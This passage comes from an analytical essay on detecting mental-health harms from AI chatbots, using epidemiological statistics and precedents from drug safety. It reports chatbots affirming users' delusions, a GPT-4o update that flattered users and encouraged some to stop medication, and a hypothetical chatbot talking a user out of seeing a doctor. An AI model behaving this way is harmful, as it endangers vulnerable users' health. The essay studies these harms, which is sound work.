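A clean result would not be conclusive. If a company sees no bad replies in n replays, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. After a hundred clean replays, the rate could still be 3%, which would be very high for a product with 300 million users. The replay also has no real user, so once the model gives a different reply, the next message in the log no longer follows from it. The company then has to stop or have another model play the user.

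### Whether it changed the outcome

Even if a fault is proven, a particular patient might have become ill without it. In the invented example, the chatbot's users would have 7,500 psychotic episodes a month without a fault, and a fault might add 50. An assessor who knew only that a patient was one of these 7,550 people would put the chance that the fault caused the illness at 0.7%.

A transcript can raise that figure a lot. Suppose that in all 50 of the additional cases the log shows the chatbot affirming the patient's delusions for weeks, and that 1 in 500 of the other patients has a similar log. That would be 15 people, so the chance that the fault caused the illness of someone with such a log would be:

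50 ÷ (50 + 15) = 77%

But people who are already psychotic may well bring their delusions to a chatbot, which may then agree with them. If 1 in 5 of the other patients had such a log, there would be 1,500 such patients, and the chance would fall to about 3%. The result depends almost entirely on how often the chatbot affirms the delusions of people who would have been ill anyway. The *JAMA Psychiatry* test suggests this may happen often, at least with the versions it covered. A company could find out by asking for permission to read the logs of patients whose psychosis clearly began before they used its product.

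When bad responses are common, as they are in conversations about suicide, finding one reveals less about any single case. A company that waited for proof in an individual case would therefore have the most difficulty getting it when its product responded badly most often.

A chat log is better evidence of influence when it shows the chatbot changing a user's decision than when it shows the chatbot generally agreeing with the user's beliefs. Suppose a user writes that he is going to stop talking to the chatbot and see a doctor, the chatbot persuades him not to, and he cancels the appointment. The log shows that the chatbot changed his decision, but it can't show whether the doctor could have helped.

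### Why suicide is harder to assess

After a suicide, investigators cannot stop the exposure (dechallenge), restart it (rechallenge) or ask the person what made the difference. On the Naranjo scale, a death after heavy chatbot use would typically gain 2 points for timing and lose 1 for other possible causes, for a total of 1, the lowest score rated "possible". Suicide usually has several causes, and the intention to die can come and go within hours. A small influence might therefore determine whether someone dies or survives, and leave no sign that it did.

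*She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports that Sophie Rottenberg, who died at 29, had confided her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot and not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. In the months after a death like hers, relatives and doctors can usually piece together some of what the person had been thinking, but they do so from what the person told other people.

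At least two accounts fit these facts. Without ChatGPT, she might eventually have told one of those people, who could have tried to keep her safe. If so, the chatbot may have contributed to her death by taking the place of a person, however well it replied. Or she might have told nobody, and the chatbot was the only listener with any chance of persuading her to get help. Her conversations would read the same under both accounts, and the people who knew her best can't say which is right, because she kept these thoughts from them.

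OpenAI could replay her messages and count how often a given model urges the user to tell someone, but it could not find out whether she would have told anyone. Similarly, the company that received the father's letter can probably establish within days how its chatbot treats users like the son, but it may never learn whether the chatbot caused his death. If it waited for proof of causation, it would almost never make changes in response to a suicide.

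## Does a missing population trend mean the harm is absent?

The company in the invented example may never find out whether its chatbot caused the son's death, but it knows that neither suicides nor psychiatric admissions have risen in any country where the chatbot is popular. How reassuring this is depends on how many extra deaths or admissions could occur without visibly changing the national figures.

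### How large a harm has to be before it shows

The United States recorded 48,824 suicides in 2024, according to Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson (2026), in *Mortality in the United States*. If chatbots caused 200 additional deaths a year, the total would rise by 0.4%. But the total also varies by chance, even when nothing relevant has changed. For a count of rare, independent events, the standard deviation, which measures the typical size of that variation, is about the square root of the count:

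√48,824 ≈ 221

The 200 additional deaths would therefore be smaller than the ordinary effect of chance.

Statisticians use the word "power" for the probability that a test detects an effect that really exists, and they usually want it to be at least 80%. To reach that when comparing one year with the year before, at the usual 5% significance level, they would need about 875 additional deaths, or 1.8% of the total. (The standard deviation of the difference between two years is √2 × 221, or about 312, and the two conventions together require an effect 2.8 times as large.)

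Actual suicide totals have changed by amounts like these without anyone blaming chatbots. KFF's *Suicide Deaths* shows the American total peaking at 49,476 in 2022. Becker's Behavioral Health's *US suicide rate declines 2%* gives a total of 49,316 for 2023. The total then fell by 492 in 2024, and chance could have produced even that fall.

Late records can also change the direction of a trend. Using the death certificates available in May 2026, Ahmad and colleagues counted 48,789 suicides in 2025, 35 fewer than in 2024. By September, KFF's *Early Data Show Uptick in Suicide Deaths in 2025* (2026) reported nearly 250 more suicides in 2025 than in 2024. The revision was larger than the 200 deaths in the example. Final figures for a year usually come out about 11 months after it ends, so a company that insisted on them could wait almost two years for figures that include a January death.

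A steady total can also hide changes in opposite directions. KFF found that deaths by one method reached a record in 2025 while deaths by all other methods continued to fall. If chatbots contributed to 200 suicides and prevented 200 others, the total would not change, but a developer could still fix the fault that harmed the first group without losing whatever helped the second.

Emergency departments provide faster data, usually within a day of a patient's visit. *Emergency Department Visits for Suspected Suicide Attempts* (Singichetti, Cammack and colleagues) reports that such visits fell from 16.6 to 15.5 per 10,000 emergency visits between 2021 and 2025. The share fell by 21% among people aged 12 to 17 but rose by 15% among those aged 55 to 64. Despite its overall fall, the teenage share rose between 2024 and 2025, from 73.3 to 78.9 per 10,000, so people could cite the teenage figures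 for or against the view that chatbots are harmless.

Both arguments would be weak. Teenagers' visits for suspected suicide attempts rose by only 2% in that last year, and their share of all teenagers' visits rose mostly because teenagers made fewer visits for other reasons. The starting point also makes the trend hard to interpret, because attempts among adolescents were unusually high in early 2021, during the pandemic. Singichetti and colleagues did not measure chatbot use, and no published study yet seems to test whether the spread of chatbots since 2022 has changed rates of suicide or psychiatric admission.

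Such a study would be difficult, partly because chatbot use grew in most rich countries at about the same time, leaving few comparable populations without it. Rates of psychosis also change for reasons unrelated to chatbots. The University of Ottawa's *More Ontarians are being diagnosed with psychosis* reports that diagnoses of psychotic disorders among Ontarians aged 14 to 20 rose from 62.5 to 99.7 per 100,000 between 1997 and 2023, and the researchers don't yet know why. The rise averaged about 1.8% a year, and almost all of it happened before ChatGPT existed. If the invented chatbot caused 50 additional psychotic episodes a month on top of 7,500, the increase would be 0.7%, less than half of Ontario's average yearly rise.

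A flat trend should therefore hardly change the company's estimate that its chatbot is at fault, which was 17.4% after the company read the transcripts. Suppose the national figures had a 95% probability of staying flat if the chatbot was harmless and 93% if it had the fault. Bayes' rule would then lower the estimate only to 17.1%.

The same figures would be strong evidence against a much larger harm. If chatbots had raised American suicides by 10%, they would be causing about 4,900 extra deaths a year. The decline between 2022 and 2024 would be hard to explain unless something else had prevented even more deaths.

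### Harms that stand out after a few cases

Detection is far easier when a harm almost never happens without the product. Bromide poisoning, which put a man in a Seattle hospital after he consulted ChatGPT about his health, is now very rare. If a region normally had one case every ten years, the probability of three or more cases in one year by chance would be about 1 in 6,500. Three additional cases of psychosis in the same region would attract no attention. This difference helps explain why a handful of cases were enough to link the hormone drug DES to a rare cancer, while the painkiller rofecoxib, which raised the risk of heart attacks, stayed on the market for years.

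Psychosis and suicide are too common for the additional cases to stand out among all users, but a company can look for the harm in a smaller group. Suppose that all 50 additional episodes a month occur among the one million people who use the invented chatbot for more than three hours a day. At the background rate, this group would have 25 episodes a month, so the fault would triple the number to 75. The greater vulnerability of heavy users in Buck and Maheux's survey could explain only about 1.8 times the background rate.

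The size of an experiment depends on the same choice. To detect an increase of 0.7% in psychotic episodes with 80% power, researchers would have to follow about 1.2 billion people with the chatbot and 1.2 billion without it for a year. To detect a doubling, they would need about 80,000 in each group.

Developers sometimes have the opposite kind of result, a test in which nothing bad happened. Suppose that a company follows 10,000 users and finds no case of some harm. If each user has a risk p, the probability of finding no case is (1 − p) to the power of 10,000. At the 95% confidence level, the highest risk that the company can't rule out is the one that makes this probability 5%:

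(1 − p)^10,000 = 0.05

p ≈ 3 ÷ 10,000

This is the "rule of three", the same 3/n limit that applied to clean replays. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A risk of 3 in 10,000 would mean 240,000 people harmed among the 800 million who used ChatGPT each week in late 2025, and 360,000 among the 1.2 billion who use it now. To rule out a risk above one in a million, a company would have to follow 3 million users and find no cases.

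A company would also need to be sure of finding every case that occurred. With a background rate of 30 psychotic episodes per 100,000 people a year, 10,000 users would average three episodes a year even without a chatbot, and the chance of having none would be about 5%. If a company reported a year without any psychosis in such a group, the most likely explanation would be that it had missed some cases.

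### Methods between a case report and a trend

Drug and vaccine regulators have several ways to find a harm that is too common for a few cases to stand out and too small to affect national figures. One is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR), which was 4 for psychosis in the imaginary database of software complaints. If psychosis had nothing to do with the product, about one of the 200 complaints about the chatbot would mention it. Four did, but with so few the ratio is imprecise, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.5 to 11.

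The result also depends on what counts as "other software". Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 other complaints are about rival chatbots and that 20 of those mention psychosis:

| Product | Complaints that mention psychosis | Other complaints | PRR of the company's chatbot against this group |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's chatbot | 4 | 196 | – |
| Rival chatbots | 20 | 980 | 1 |
| Software other than chatbots | 30 | 8,970 | 6 |
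| All other software | 50 | 9,950 | 4 |

A proportional reporting ratio (PRR) of 1 does not rule out harm, because comparing chatbots with one another would hide a fault they all share. Comparing cancer drugs with one another can likewise hide the heart damage that many of them cause.

AI has no database in which analysts could do this properly. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* that the best-known AI incident databases collect separate news events about any AI system. Analysts can therefore do little more than tabulate rough frequencies by type and severity. Multiple stories about the same person also inflate the counts. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* reviewed 71 news articles about psychiatric crises linked to chatbots and found that they described only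 36 different cases.

Another method compares the number of cases among users with the number expected from the background rate. Suppose that 200,000 heavy users let researchers link their chatbot accounts to their medical records. At 30 episodes per 100,000 people a year, the researchers would expect 60 first psychotic episodes in a year. If they observed 90, the ratio would be 1.5, with a confidence interval from about 1.2 to 1.8. Chance would be unlikely to explain the excess, but heavy users' greater vulnerability could still account for all of it. To rule that out, the researchers would need a background rate, which nobody has, for people who were equally lonely, sleepless or unwell but did not use chatbots.

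Vaccine safety is easier to analyze than chatbot safety. A vaccination happens on a recorded date, so analysts can count the cases in the days that follow and compare that count with one from an ordinary period. People may use a chatbot every day for a year, with no obvious moment to start counting. Health services also hold both vaccination records and diagnoses, but for chatbots, the company has the usage records and the hospital has the diagnoses.

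A company that is watching for harm would also want to check its figures regularly, which creates a further problem. If it tested each week's cases separately at the 5% level, it would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.95^52). Sequential tests allow for repeated checking. In the classic version, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, analysts keep a running score of how well the data fit one hypothesis compared with another. To compare a doubled risk with no increase, the score is:

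cases so far × ln 2 − expected cases so far

The company would raise an alarm if the score reached 2.77, and conclude that the risk had not doubled if the score fell to −1.56. These limits give roughly a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of missing a real doubling.

With 100,000 heavy users, the company would expect 2.5 episodes a month. Eight episodes in the first month would give a score of 8 × 0.693 − 2.5 = 3.05, enough for an alarm. Four episodes in the first two months would give 4 × 0.693 − 5 = −2.23, and the company could stop the test. If the risk had doubled, the test would typically detect it in about three months, much sooner than the company could get final national statistics.

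But the company would need diagnoses within weeks and a product that stayed the same for three months to run this test, and it has neither. If it replaces its model every two months, it will be testing a mixture of old and new models. It could more easily apply a sequential test to its chatbot's behaviour, such as the share of conversations in which the chatbot affirms an obvious delusion, because its logs record conversations as they happen.

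### Combining reports from the public

Dai and colleagues propose a system of "aggregated individual reporting" for AI. Anyone affected by a particular system could report a bad experience with it. The organisation running the scheme would combine the reports over time and act if it found a pattern. In their ChatGPT example, users would submit transcripts with notes, and OpenAI would return to an earlier model if the reports showed that a new one was dangerously sycophantic. Dai and colleagues know of no such public scheme in mainstream use for AI.

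The proposal starts from the view that one bad experience does not necessarily mean the system is faulty, but many similar ones might. Dai and colleagues support this by comparing two American databases. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint about a bank to that bank, which must respond. Academics have found worrying patterns in the complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or new law that resulted. Analysts at VAERS, the national system for reports about vaccines, look for harms reported unusually often and have discovered several side effects that way.

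VAERS also helped to show who was at risk of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. Doctors first described individual cases, and later analyses of VAERS reports indicated that the additional risk was limited to younger men. Dai and colleagues argue that analysts could have found this sooner if they had divided the reports by age and sex from the start. A chatbot scheme could similarly divide its reports by hours of use, age or psychiatric history.

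Social media already works as a crude version of such a scheme. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users and encourage some to stop taking their medication. Complaints spread on Twitter, and OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Around the same time, Reddit users were describing people close to them who had developed "spiritual delusions" over longer periods with ChatGPT, but these reports drew no comparable response. Dai and colleagues suggest that likes and retweets made it obvious how many people shared the first complaint, while Reddit threads and magazine articles presented the delusions as individual stories. They acknowledge that the delusions were also harder to fix, since undoing one update would not have been enough. With only two episodes to compare, the difference in format may have had little effect on the response.

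Any scheme of this kind depends on someone noticing a problem. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 reports of mental health harm linked to chatbots, and 40.5% described a loss of insight, meaning the person did not recognise their own illness. Relatives, partners, friends and others supplied 90 of the reports. Four reports mentioned a death by suicide, which only someone else could have reported. A button in the chatbot for reporting bad replies would miss most cases like these. Dai and colleagues leave open the possibility of accepting reports from family and friends.

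Of the 185 reports, 102 involved delusions, and 47 of those included a belief that the AI was conscious, so aggregating the reports helps show what form these delusions take. It can't show how common they are, because nobody knows how many people the respondents were drawn from. A company that ran its own reporting scheme could divide the number of reports by its number of users, but it could also ignore an unwelcome result. An outside body would have less reason to ignore the result but would know little beyond the reports themselves. Giving an outside body a legal right to the company's usage figures would largely solve both problems.

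### What hospital records contain

Researchers can also search medical records, which don't depend on anyone filing a report about a chatbot. The Vanderbilt study, which found 28 patients whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use, began after clinicians there noticed more patients with AI-related delusions, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). Bergson and colleagues searched mental health notes from December 2022 to April 2026 for AI-related terms. They kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder, and two researchers removed accidental matches by hand.

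That left 73 patients, including the 28. Another 17 had used AI in ways that seemed harmless, such as looking for recipes, and the remaining 28 had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use. The two researchers gave the same classification in 86% of cases, and a third researcher settled the rest.

Seventeen of the 28 patients whose psychosis had worsened were in their first episode, compared with 3 of the 17 whose chatbot use was harmless and 8 of the 28 who had delusions about AI. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people in the early stages of psychosis may be especially vulnerable. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, told Psychiatric News that such patients are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them. But doctors may also question patients more thoroughly during a first episode, when no earlier diagnosis explains the symptoms, and so be more likely to hear about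 a chatbot.

The timing of the cases is ambiguous for a similar reason. Bergson and colleagues found that the interactions of 24 of the 28 patients entered the records after OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model they note was known for sycophancy, in May 2024. The months after its release made up about 57% of the study period, so an even spread would have put about 16 patients in those months. The higher number could reflect the model's sycophancy, but more people were also using chatbots by then, and doctors had heard more about the risks. The researchers acknowledge that their study's design can't separate these explanations.

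*AI and mental health* (Petrova, 2026) describes an earlier Danish study with a similar design, led by Søren Dinesen Østergaard. The researchers searched more than ten million notes on nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients, written between September 2022 and June 2025. They looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings that ChatGPT had suggested. The search found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two researchers read the notes independently and agreed on 38 patients whom chatbot use might have harmed. Delusions were the most common problem, with 11 cases. There were also six cases of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and five of eating disorders. Another 32 patients had used chatbots in ways that seemed helpful.

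The 38 Danish patients are about 0.07% of those in the search, five times the Vanderbilt share of 0.013%. Most of the gap arises because the Danish researchers counted a wider range of harms, since their 11 cases of delusions alone are 0.02%. Neither figure estimates the risk to people who use chatbots, because neither group of researchers knew how many of their patients used them.

Like the Vanderbilt study, the Danish one relied on what clinicians happened to write down. Østergaard told Aarhus University that it had found only "the tip of the iceberg". If just one in ten of the Danish patients used a chatbot, that would be 5,400 people, and the notes mentioned chatbots for 126, or about one in 43 of them. The true number of harmed patients could be several times the recorded 38. Multiplying 38 by 43 would probably overestimate it, though, because staff are more likely to write about a chatbot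 when it seems to be causing trouble.

Patients may not mention the chatbot either. A patient who believes that a chatbot has revealed a conspiracy is more likely to complain about the conspirators than about the chatbot. This limits what can be inferred from Torous's observation, in the Harvard Gazette, that people generally aren't arriving at hospital and blaming AI for their condition.

Asking patients better questions about chatbot use would improve the data but make the trend harder to interpret. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a case report that also calls for population studies, recommends asking patients which models they use, what for, how often, and with what effect on their work and relationships. If hospitals started doing this, recorded cases would jump even if chatbots had become no more dangerous, so a rising count can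 mislead people as easily as a flat one. The number of potentially harmful cases in the Danish records has already risen over time, and Østergaard attributes part of the increase to greater awareness among staff.

Routine questions about chatbot use would, however, allow a fairer comparison between patients. Suppose a hospital asks 200 people in a first psychotic episode, and 200 similar people treated for injuries, how much they used chatbots in the month before they fell ill or were hurt. If 60 of the first group and 40 of the second were heavy users, the odds of heavy use would be 1.7 times as high among the patients with psychosis, with a confidence interval from about 1.1 to 2.7. Researchers would still have to check the chat logs to see whether the heavy use began before the first symptoms. But they could get an answer from 400 people in one city, without waiting for national admissions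 to change.

### What the developer's own figures measure

The most widely quoted figures on chatbots and mental illness come from a developer, OpenAI. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of weekly users and signs of suicidal planning in 0.15%. These shares correspond to 560,000 and 1.2 million people a week, and the two groups overlap. Among messages, 0.01% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.05% showed explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent.

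These figures measure how many distressed people use ChatGPT. They don't show whether a user was ill before opening the app or became ill after weeks of conversation. Many people are in distress whether or not they use chatbots. Singichetti and colleagues cite an estimate that 2.9 million Americans aged 12 and over, about 1% of that age group, attempted suicide in 2024. So signs of suicidal planning among 0.15% of users in a week don't suggest that ChatGPT's users are better or worse off than other people.

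The Vanderbilt figure of 0.013% has little in common with OpenAI's 0.07%, although Bergson and colleagues write that their figure "converges" with it. Theirs covers more than three years and is the share of mental health patients whose psychosis seemed to have worsened because of chatbot use. OpenAI counted the share of all users who showed possible signs of illness in one week, whatever the cause. The Danish figure's almost exact match with OpenAI's is equally uninformative.

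A developer could learn more about causation from a gradual release. If it gave a new model to a randomly chosen half of its users for two weeks, the two halves would contain similar numbers of people who were already ill. A higher rate of apparent delusions in one half would be evidence that the model used by that half was causing or worsening them. With hundreds of millions of users, the developer could detect a difference of a few percent within a week, far sooner than a change in hospital admissions could be detected.

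Filters that flag conversations are poor at revealing changes in a rare problem, so the steady share of flagged conversations was weak reassurance for the company in the invented example. OpenAI compares the difficulty to medical screening. If a disease affects one person in 10,000, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

Suppose that one conversation in 10,000 shows real signs of psychosis, and that the filter is right 99% of the time for conversations of either kind. The middle column below gives the results for a million conversations, and the right-hand column gives the results if the number of real cases doubles:

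| | One real case in 10,000 | Two real cases in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases | 100 | 200 |
| Real cases flagged | 99 | 198 |
| Other conversations flagged | 9,999 | 9,998 |
| Total flags | 10,098 | 10,196 |
| Share of flags that are real | 1.0% | 1.9% |

Only about 1% of the flags are real cases, so if the real cases doubled, the total number of flags would rise by about 1%. A company that tracked the total would probably notice nothing. The total would rise by the same amount, about 100 flags, if the filter wrongly flagged 1.01% of ordinary conversations instead of 1%.

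A filter like this would flag about 1% of conversations even if every user were well, so OpenAI's estimates can't be raw counts from one. OpenAI must have used a much more precise filter or corrected for false positives. It cautions that small differences in measurement can greatly change numbers this low, and that future figures may not be directly comparable with past ones. If the 0.07% became 0.05% or 0.10% next year, outsiders could not tell from that alone whether users or the method had changed.

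The invented company could get a more useful number by having clinicians read a random sample of flagged conversations. In a sample of 10,000, they would find about 98 real cases before the doubling and 194 after it, a difference far too large to be due to chance. But this would take a lot of reading, nearly all of it private conversations of people who were not psychotic. A second, more accurate filter could remove most of those conversations first, provided the company checked how many real cases it also removed.

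## How often early case reports about drugs and devices proved right

The invented company guessed that there was a 5% chance of a fault in its chatbot before any reports arrived, and raised this to 17.4% after reading the transcripts. Such guesses can be compared with the record in medicine, where doctors have published their suspicions about drugs for decades and a few researchers have later checked whether those suspicions proved right.

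### What became of published suspicions

*Validity of anecdotal reports of suspected adverse drug reactions* (Venning, 1982) checked the first reports of new side effects that four leading medical journals had published in 1963 against what doctors had learned in the 18 years since. Of the 52 reports, 5 were planned studies and 47 were anecdotal, many describing a single patient. Venning, a medical officer at the British health department, judged that 35 of the 47 anecdotal reports (74%) were clearly correct.

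That figure makes early case reports look more reliable than it should, because 28 of the 35 hardly needed a follow-up. In 14 reports the cause was obvious, for instance because the patient had collapsed straight after taking the drug or had reacted to a new form of a medicine already known to cause the same reaction. Another 14 were convincing for other reasons. Five of them included a positive rechallenge. In eight, the known pharmacology made the harm predictable or at least logical. The last described five patients with the same syndrome who had all taken degraded tetracycline, and coincidence was hard to believe because both the syndrome and the exposure were rare.

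The remaining 19 were suspicions without support of this kind. Later evidence confirmed seven of them, or 37%.

The number of patients in a report was only a rough guide to whether it would prove right. Fifteen of the 28 convincing reports described a single patient, as did nine of the 12 that nobody had managed to confirm. A plausible mechanism didn't guarantee that a report was right either. Hydralazine, a drug for high blood pressure, had caused benign tumours in animals, but Venning found no proof that it caused cancer in people.

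Venning thought that a group of reports in which up to two-thirds might be false alarms could not be "a logical basis for any regulatory action". This is too sweeping if each measure has its own threshold. The company needed at least a 10% chance that a report was right to change its chatbot's system prompt, and a 75% chance to withdraw the chatbot, so a 37% chance would justify the first measure but not the second.

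Later surveys found much less confirmation. *Case reports of suspected adverse drug reactions* (Loke, Price and colleagues, 2006) followed up 63 suspected reactions that five journals had published in 1997. About six years later, nobody had examined 52 of them in detail, and controlled studies supported only three. *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021* (Loke, Mattishent and Navaneetharaja, 2024) found no confirmatory study for any of 56 newly published signals. Those signals came from statistical comparisons such as the proportional reporting ratio, which an outside researcher can run by the hundred in a public database. They are therefore a different kind of evidence from a doctor's account of a patient. For one of the 56, miscarriage with certain antiviral drugs, a later study found no association between the drugs and poor birth outcomes.

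Most unconfirmed suspicions have never been tested, so these results don't establish a hit rate of 5% or zero. The share of the 63 suspicions from 1997 that were right could be anywhere from 5% (3 of 63), if all 52 neglected ones were false, to 87% (55 of 63), if all 52 were true. Both figures count as false the eight suspicions that researchers examined without finding support in controlled studies.

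Some suspicions are also very hard to check. Eight of Venning's 12 unconfirmed reports concerned rare conditions, mostly blood disorders, that may affect so few users of a drug that nobody ever publishes a second case. The other four concerned common problems, such as hair loss in women on the contraceptive pill, where more anecdotes would prove nothing and only a large study would help. Such studies can take a long time. The suspicion that the pill could cause heart attacks, one of the seven that proved right, was first verified seven years after the 1963 report and took 13 years to win general acceptance. Withdrawing a drug can also prevent confirmation. The antidepressant phenoxypropazine went off the market because of suspected liver damage, so no further patients took it and the suspicion could not be confirmed.

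Regulators often act without waiting for published proof. *Characterization and corroboration of safety signals* (2022) covers 603 potential signals that the FDA reported from its database between 2008 and 2019. By the end of 2021 the agency had resolved 413, and 78% of those had led to action, nearly always a change to the drug's label. Among 57 resolved signals with relevant published research, the research corroborated the FDA's action for only 17. The FDA may have had evidence that it didn't publish, or it may have acted on weaker evidence. A label change is one of the lighter measures, so acting on moderate evidence could be reasonable, but the 78% doesn't measure how often the suspicions were true.

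The company can use these surveys to check the 17.4% but not the original 5%, because they cover only suspicions that a doctor had already thought worth writing up and an editor worth printing. Among unsupported suspicions, 37% were confirmed in Venning's survey and 5% in the 1997 group, where most went unexamined. The 17.4% falls between these two results, so it is at least not absurd.

All of these researchers began with reports and asked which were true. Venning (1983), in *Identification of adverse reactions to new drugs. III*, instead began with 18 important reactions that doctors already accepted, and traced how each was first noticed. The first alert was almost always anecdotal. In *In Defense of Case Reports and Case Series* (2001), the epidemiologist Jan Vandenbroucke claims more generally that case reports are highly sensitive for detecting anything new. A company that ignored anecdotes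 would therefore miss the usual first warning of a real harm, even though many anecdotes are never confirmed. Such a survey can't include harms that nobody discovered, however, and those may be the ones that produced no striking cases.

### Why withdrawals can't prove that the alarms were right

Case reports have often been enough to get a drug withdrawn. Onakpoya and colleagues reviewed 462 withdrawn medicines and found that case reports were the best evidence behind 330 of the withdrawals (71%). The share was 85% for drugs launched in the 1950s, 64% for those launched in the 1990s, and 35% for those launched between 2000 and 2008. The last figure is based on only 26 drugs and excludes any launched in those years but withdrawn after 2013, when the review's data end.

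The 330 were not necessarily correct alarms, because a withdrawal shows only that a regulator or manufacturer was worried enough to act. Regulators and manufacturers did not always agree with one another. Of the 462 medicines, 179 were withdrawn in only one country and 43 worldwide. Differences in how much each country used a medicine, or in whether it had alternatives, could explain some of the disagreement, but some regulators may have been wrong. The list also leaves out alarms that regulators investigated and dismissed, so nobody can use it to calculate what share of alarms were true.

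Sometimes researchers can use a better test, a dechallenge for a whole population, by checking whether the harm declines once people stop taking the drug. *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2015) gives two examples. Deaths from asthma fell markedly in New Zealand after the inhaled drug fenoterol went off the market, and a painful muscle and blood disorder became much rarer after the withdrawal of the supplement L-tryptophan. For other drugs on the paper's list, the link to the deaths was never clear, and people still argue about whether the withdrawal was justified.

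Their main concern was delay. They identified 81 drugs launched after 1950 that were later withdrawn because of deaths. Of these, 31 were withdrawn within a year of the first reported death and another 12 within the second year. The other 38 (47%) stayed on sale for more than two years. Some of that delay must have led to further deaths, though the choice was less clear at the time than it looks in hindsight. A first death can easily be a coincidence, and the 81 exclude every drug that stayed on sale after a suspicious death because it turned out to be safe.

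Deaths were discovered sooner with newer drugs, but the interval between the first death and withdrawal did not consistently shrink over 60 years. Onakpoya and colleagues recommend faster investigations and, where appropriate, early suspensions, which are easier to reverse than permanent withdrawals.

Averages conceal what made some alarms persuasive. Six well-known episodes differ widely in how many cases it took:

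| Product | Early evidence | Exposure | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide, a sedative | 41 of 46 mothers of affected babies had taken it (November 1961) | Sold in more than 40 countries | Off the German and British markets within about two weeks |
| DES, a hormone drug | 8 rare cancers, 7 of them after exposure in the womb (April 1971) | An estimated 5 to 10 million American mothers and children | FDA warning against use in pregnancy (November 1971) |
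| RotaShield, a rotavirus vaccine | 15 reports of bowel obstruction (July 1999) | About 1.5 million doses | Suspension in July 1999, withdrawal in October |
| Janssen's COVID-19 vaccine | 6 cases of unusual blood clots (April 2021) | About 6.8 million doses | Ten-day pause, then a warning |
| Guidant's Prizm 2 defibrillator | 1 death, and 25 similar failures known to the company (spring 2005) | About 26,000 devices | Warning to doctors in May 2005, recall in June |
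| Rofecoxib, a painkiller | Extra heart attacks in clinical trials (2000 and 2004) | About 80 million patients | Withdrawal in September 2004 |

### Harms that almost never happened before

Thalidomide caused phocomelia, in which babies are born with very short or missing limbs. The German paediatrician Widukind Lenz estimated that about one baby in 50,000 had such deformities before the drug appeared, according to Papers Past's *Every 200th German Baby “Deformed By*, an August 1962 news report. One hospital delivered four babies with phocomelia within a few months in 1961, after seeing none in more than 20,000 births over the previous decade. At Lenz's background rate, a hospital of that size would have about a one in ten million chance of delivering four or more such babies in a whole year.

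The same hospital saw no rise in its overall rate of severe malformations. Anyone watching only that rate would have concluded that nothing was wrong, even though the staff had four babies with a condition they had hardly ever seen.

Lenz asked the mothers what they had taken, and 41 of 46 had used thalidomide early in pregnancy. He presented this result on 18 November 1961, according to McCredie's *The thalidomide story*. The James Lind Library's *thalidomide an unanticipated adverse effect* reports that he also compared the defect's frequency among the drug's users with its expected frequency in the general population. William McBride, an Australian obstetrician, independently came to the same suspicion. In a three-paragraph letter to the *Lancet*, reproduced in UNSW Embryology's *William McBride* (2016), he reported multiple severe abnormalities in almost 20% of the babies whose mothers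 had taken the drug and asked whether readers had seen anything similar.

Few medical alarms have been confirmed as completely as the one about thalidomide. McCredie notes that West Germany had thousands of affected babies and East Germany, where the drug was not on sale, had none. Births of affected babies stopped abruptly about eight months after the drug's withdrawal, which is roughly the time left in a pregnancy after the weeks when thalidomide does its damage.

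Even so, Canada kept thalidomide on sale until March 1962, more than three months after Lenz's announcement, according to *The revival of thalidomide* (2011). Before that announcement, adults who took the drug had developed lasting nerve damage in their hands and feet, but its German maker, Chemie-Grünenthal, denied the reports and settled legal threats out of court. If the company had taken those reports seriously, it might have sold far less of the drug to pregnant women. Thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 children, according to *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis* (Vargesson, 2015).

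McBride was right about thalidomide, but he was not a reliable source of later warnings. Twenty years later, he falsified data to try to implicate Debendox (also called Bendectin), another morning-sickness drug, which does not cause birth defects.

The case against DES, a synthetic hormone that doctors had prescribed from the 1940s to prevent miscarriage, was smaller and in some ways more impressive. In the late 1960s a Boston hospital saw seven young women with a type of vaginal cancer that was almost unknown at their age. One patient's mother suggested that the DES she had taken while pregnant, about two decades earlier, might be the cause. Arthur Herbst and two colleagues then compared the seven, and an eighth patient from another hospital, with 32 women of the same age born at the same hospitals. Seven of the eight patients' mothers had taken DES, and none of the other 32 women's mothers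 had.

If DES had nothing to do with the cancer, the seven exposed women could have been any of the 40. The number of ways to choose seven people from 40 is 18,643,560, and only eight of those choices put all seven among the patients. The probability of this by chance is therefore:

8 ÷ 18,643,560 ≈ 1 in 2.3 million

Later research put the risk at about one in 1,000 exposed daughters. Eight cases were enough to reveal it, despite a delay of some 20 years between the drug and the illness, because so few young women developed this cancer for any other reason. If the cancer had been common, that delay would have hidden the link completely. To prove the link, Herbst's group also needed a comparison with 32 healthy women, which was small and cheap enough to do without a national study.

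### Two vaccines and what acting on them cost

The RotaShield vaccine, which protected infants against severe diarrhoea caused by rotavirus, went on sale in the United States in 1998. By July 1999 the national vaccine database had 15 reports of intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into another and blocks it. Twelve of the infants had fallen ill within a week of a dose.

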